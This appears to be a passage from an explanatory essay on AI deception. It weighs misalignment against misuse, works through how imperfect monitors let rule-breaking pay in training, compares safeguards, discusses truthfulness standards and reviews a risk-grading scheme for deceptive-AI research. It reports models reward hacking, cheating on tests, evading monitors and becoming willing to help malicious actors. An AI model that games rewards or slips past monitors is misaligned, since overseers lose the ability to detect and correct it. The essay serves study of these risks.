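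Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the problem has a more basic source than reasoning. Suppose a model earns one point for completing a task. Honest work succeeds 20% of the time and breaking a safety rule succeeds 90% of the time, but a monitor catches 30% of violations and deducts one point for each violation it catches. Honest work then scores 0.2 on average and breaking the rule scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so training will favour breaking the rule.

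In this example, the developer could make honest work the better choice by raising the penalty above 2.33 points. But if the monitor catches only 10% of violations, the penalty has to exceed 7. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the penalty has to exceed 14. At that level honest work scores about −0.5, so the model would do best by not attempting the task.

Better monitoring helps, but Baum thinks it leaves developers in a contest where even one loss might be too many. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, because a model that can tell that training apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often real training goes wrong, but Google's accidental run and Hubinger's coding experiment both fit its predictions.

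### Each remedy on the other problem

If researchers solved misalignment completely, so that a model always did exactly what its user wanted, it would read the fraudster's script in the director's voice whenever he asked. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that some techniques for aligning AI could make misuse more dangerous, since a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to malicious users. The people who design a system could also align it with their own malevolent goals.

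The remedies for misuse do no better with the supplier form:

| Remedy | Could it have stopped the cloned voice? | Could it have stopped the invented reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes, if the service had asked for proof of the director's consent | No, because the manager's request was harmless |
| Closing accounts | Only if the fraudster had been caught before | No, because there was no dishonest user to shut out |
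| Provenance mark | Only if the clerk could have read it | No, because a genuine summary would carry the same mark |
| Deepfake detector | Possibly, if it ran during the call | No, because it looks for AI, not for falsehood |
| Honesty training | No, because the fraudster supplied the lie | Yes |
| Propensity test | No, because the inclination to deceive was his | Yes, if the developer had acted on the result |
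| Reading internal states | No, because a voice model can speak a lie without representing it as one | Possibly |

Monitoring is the main exception, and Shah and colleagues include it in both plans. The monitor checks for users seeking something dangerous in the case of misuse, and checks the model's actions in the case of misalignment. A company could use a single monitor for both, such as one that compares every factual claim in an outgoing document with its files. Such a monitor would have flagged the invented reference because the files contained no such customer, and it would also have flagged a false reference if the manager had asked for one.

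### A model that lies for nobody

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes the more ambitious idea of holding models to one standard of truth, regardless of who wants the lie. It suggests that AI systems should avoid asserting falsehoods, and that a practical first step is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are too likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

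The proposal has two advantages. It covers the supplier form, the invented refund policy and the assistant that denied being an AI, without anyone having to decide whether the system intended to deceive or a person told it to. It is also stricter than honesty. A model is honest when it repeats a false rumour it believes, but it fails this standard if it could easily have known the rumour was false.

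Forbidding a model to write anything false would most obviously rule out fiction. The model couldn't write a novel, play a villain or help someone rehearse a difficult conversation. The usual answer is that a story doesn't assert anything, because the reader knows it is a story. That answer works less well for a companion chatbot than for a novel. A lonely man whose chatbot says it missed him may treat it as a character one day and a friend the next. A clear rule would be that the model can always step out of the role, and must do so when someone sincerely asks. Gausen and colleagues proposed much the same for questions about whether a model is human.

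Deciding who is making a claim is harder when a model drafts text for someone else. Suppose a man asks a model to write to his employer that he was ill on Monday. If the model is making the claim, it should refuse until it has evidence that he was ill, which would make it useless for drafting correspondence. If the man is making the claim, the model can write the letter without asserting anything. But the same reasoning covers an email in which a fraudster poses as the director. A voice-cloning model is an even clearer case of a system that can be used to deceive without asserting anything itself.

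A truthfulness standard would do a lot to reduce the false claims models make in their own voice, but little to stop people from using models to write false claims of their own. If the standard covered every draft, models would have to check what users write about their private lives. Somebody would also have to decide which claims are false, and a government that controlled that decision could make models repeat its own version of events. A model could also meet the standard and still mislead people with true statements.

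### One capability behind both problems

A common objection to the split is that the same capability makes both problems possible. To write a good scam, a model has to predict what a listener will believe, and it needs the same skill to deceive its developer. Slattery and colleagues make this point in one category of their database, which covers systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and persuasion and lists malicious people, misaligned systems and system failures as possible sources of harm.

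*AI Deception*, the survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, calls deception an "intrinsic companion of advanced intelligence" and claims that nobody can remove it without damaging the model's core intelligence. If that is right, each advance in capability makes both problems worse, and researchers who treat them separately miss their common cause.

The claim is plausible for the ability to deceive. A good teacher has to guess what her students will misunderstand, so she could also mislead them on purpose. Removing that skill would make her a worse teacher. But having the skill doesn't mean she is inclined to mislead them. Cheating rates among capable models range from 0.8% to 50.9%, which suggests that the inclination can vary a great deal while the ability remains. The o3 result also suggests this, though the models may have recognised the tests.

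Hubinger's experiment poses a more serious challenge, because it suggests that some of the inclination is also shared. The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became willing to cooperate with malicious actors, though nobody had trained it to do so. A developer that stopped its models from learning to cheat might therefore also make them less helpful to criminals.

This is a good reason for researchers working on the two problems to share their results, and for a developer to run one test of a model's ability to deceive and use the result for both. It isn't a reason to merge the safeguards, because a fraudster can still clone a voice with someone else's model, however well a developer trains its own.

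### Grading research by what it could do

Researchers who study deception sometimes have to build models that deceive, and a fraudster could use these models. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose grading such research by its risk rather than the researcher's intent. They base the proposal on the biosafety system, in which a laboratory's precautions depend on what a germ can do, regardless of the scientist's reasons for keeping it.

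A project gets a score on five dimensions: how many basic ethical principles misuse of the work could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on people less able to protect themselves. The highest score decides the level. A project that scored 1 on four dimensions and 4 on the fifth would be at level 4, though its average is only 1.6. Each level adds to the precautions of the one below:

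| Level | Kind of research | Added precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brief deception that the researchers reveal at once | Ordinary research practice and documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a limited setting or with consent | Access controls and guidelines on publication |
| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Oversight by the institution, and methods to detect and reduce the deception |
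| 4 | Deception designed to escape detection, or that could cause irreversible harm | Notice to a regulator, outside security audits and limits on publication |

Suppose two researchers train identical chatbots to win strangers' trust and then ask for money. One wants to teach pensioners to recognise scams, and the other wants to sell the chatbot to scammers. Their intent matters a great deal in deciding which of them to prosecute. But if someone steals the first researcher's chatbot, it will work just as well for scams as the second's, so it makes sense to keep both equally secure.

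Starace and colleagues would rather structure this research than ban it, because they think nobody can learn to detect deception without studying systems that deceive. They also point out that models have developed deceptive behaviour that no researcher designed, so a ban wouldn't prevent it. The most valuable part of the proposal is the level 3 requirement to develop a detector alongside the deceptive model. This might be hard to meet, though, since researchers may only learn from an early study that they need a detector.

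Grading by risk also has a drawback, because the scores depend on imagining what somebody might do with the work. Almost any persuasive chatbot could harm a vulnerable person if a criminal had it, and the "highest score wins" rule would push cautious reviewers towards level 3 or 4. Modest studies would then require heavy precautions, and researchers would run fewer of these studies.

The scheme also depends on researchers recognising that they are doing deception research. A company that trained a model to win sales, as El and Zou did, would probably call the work marketing and not think to ask for a level, even if the model became less truthful.
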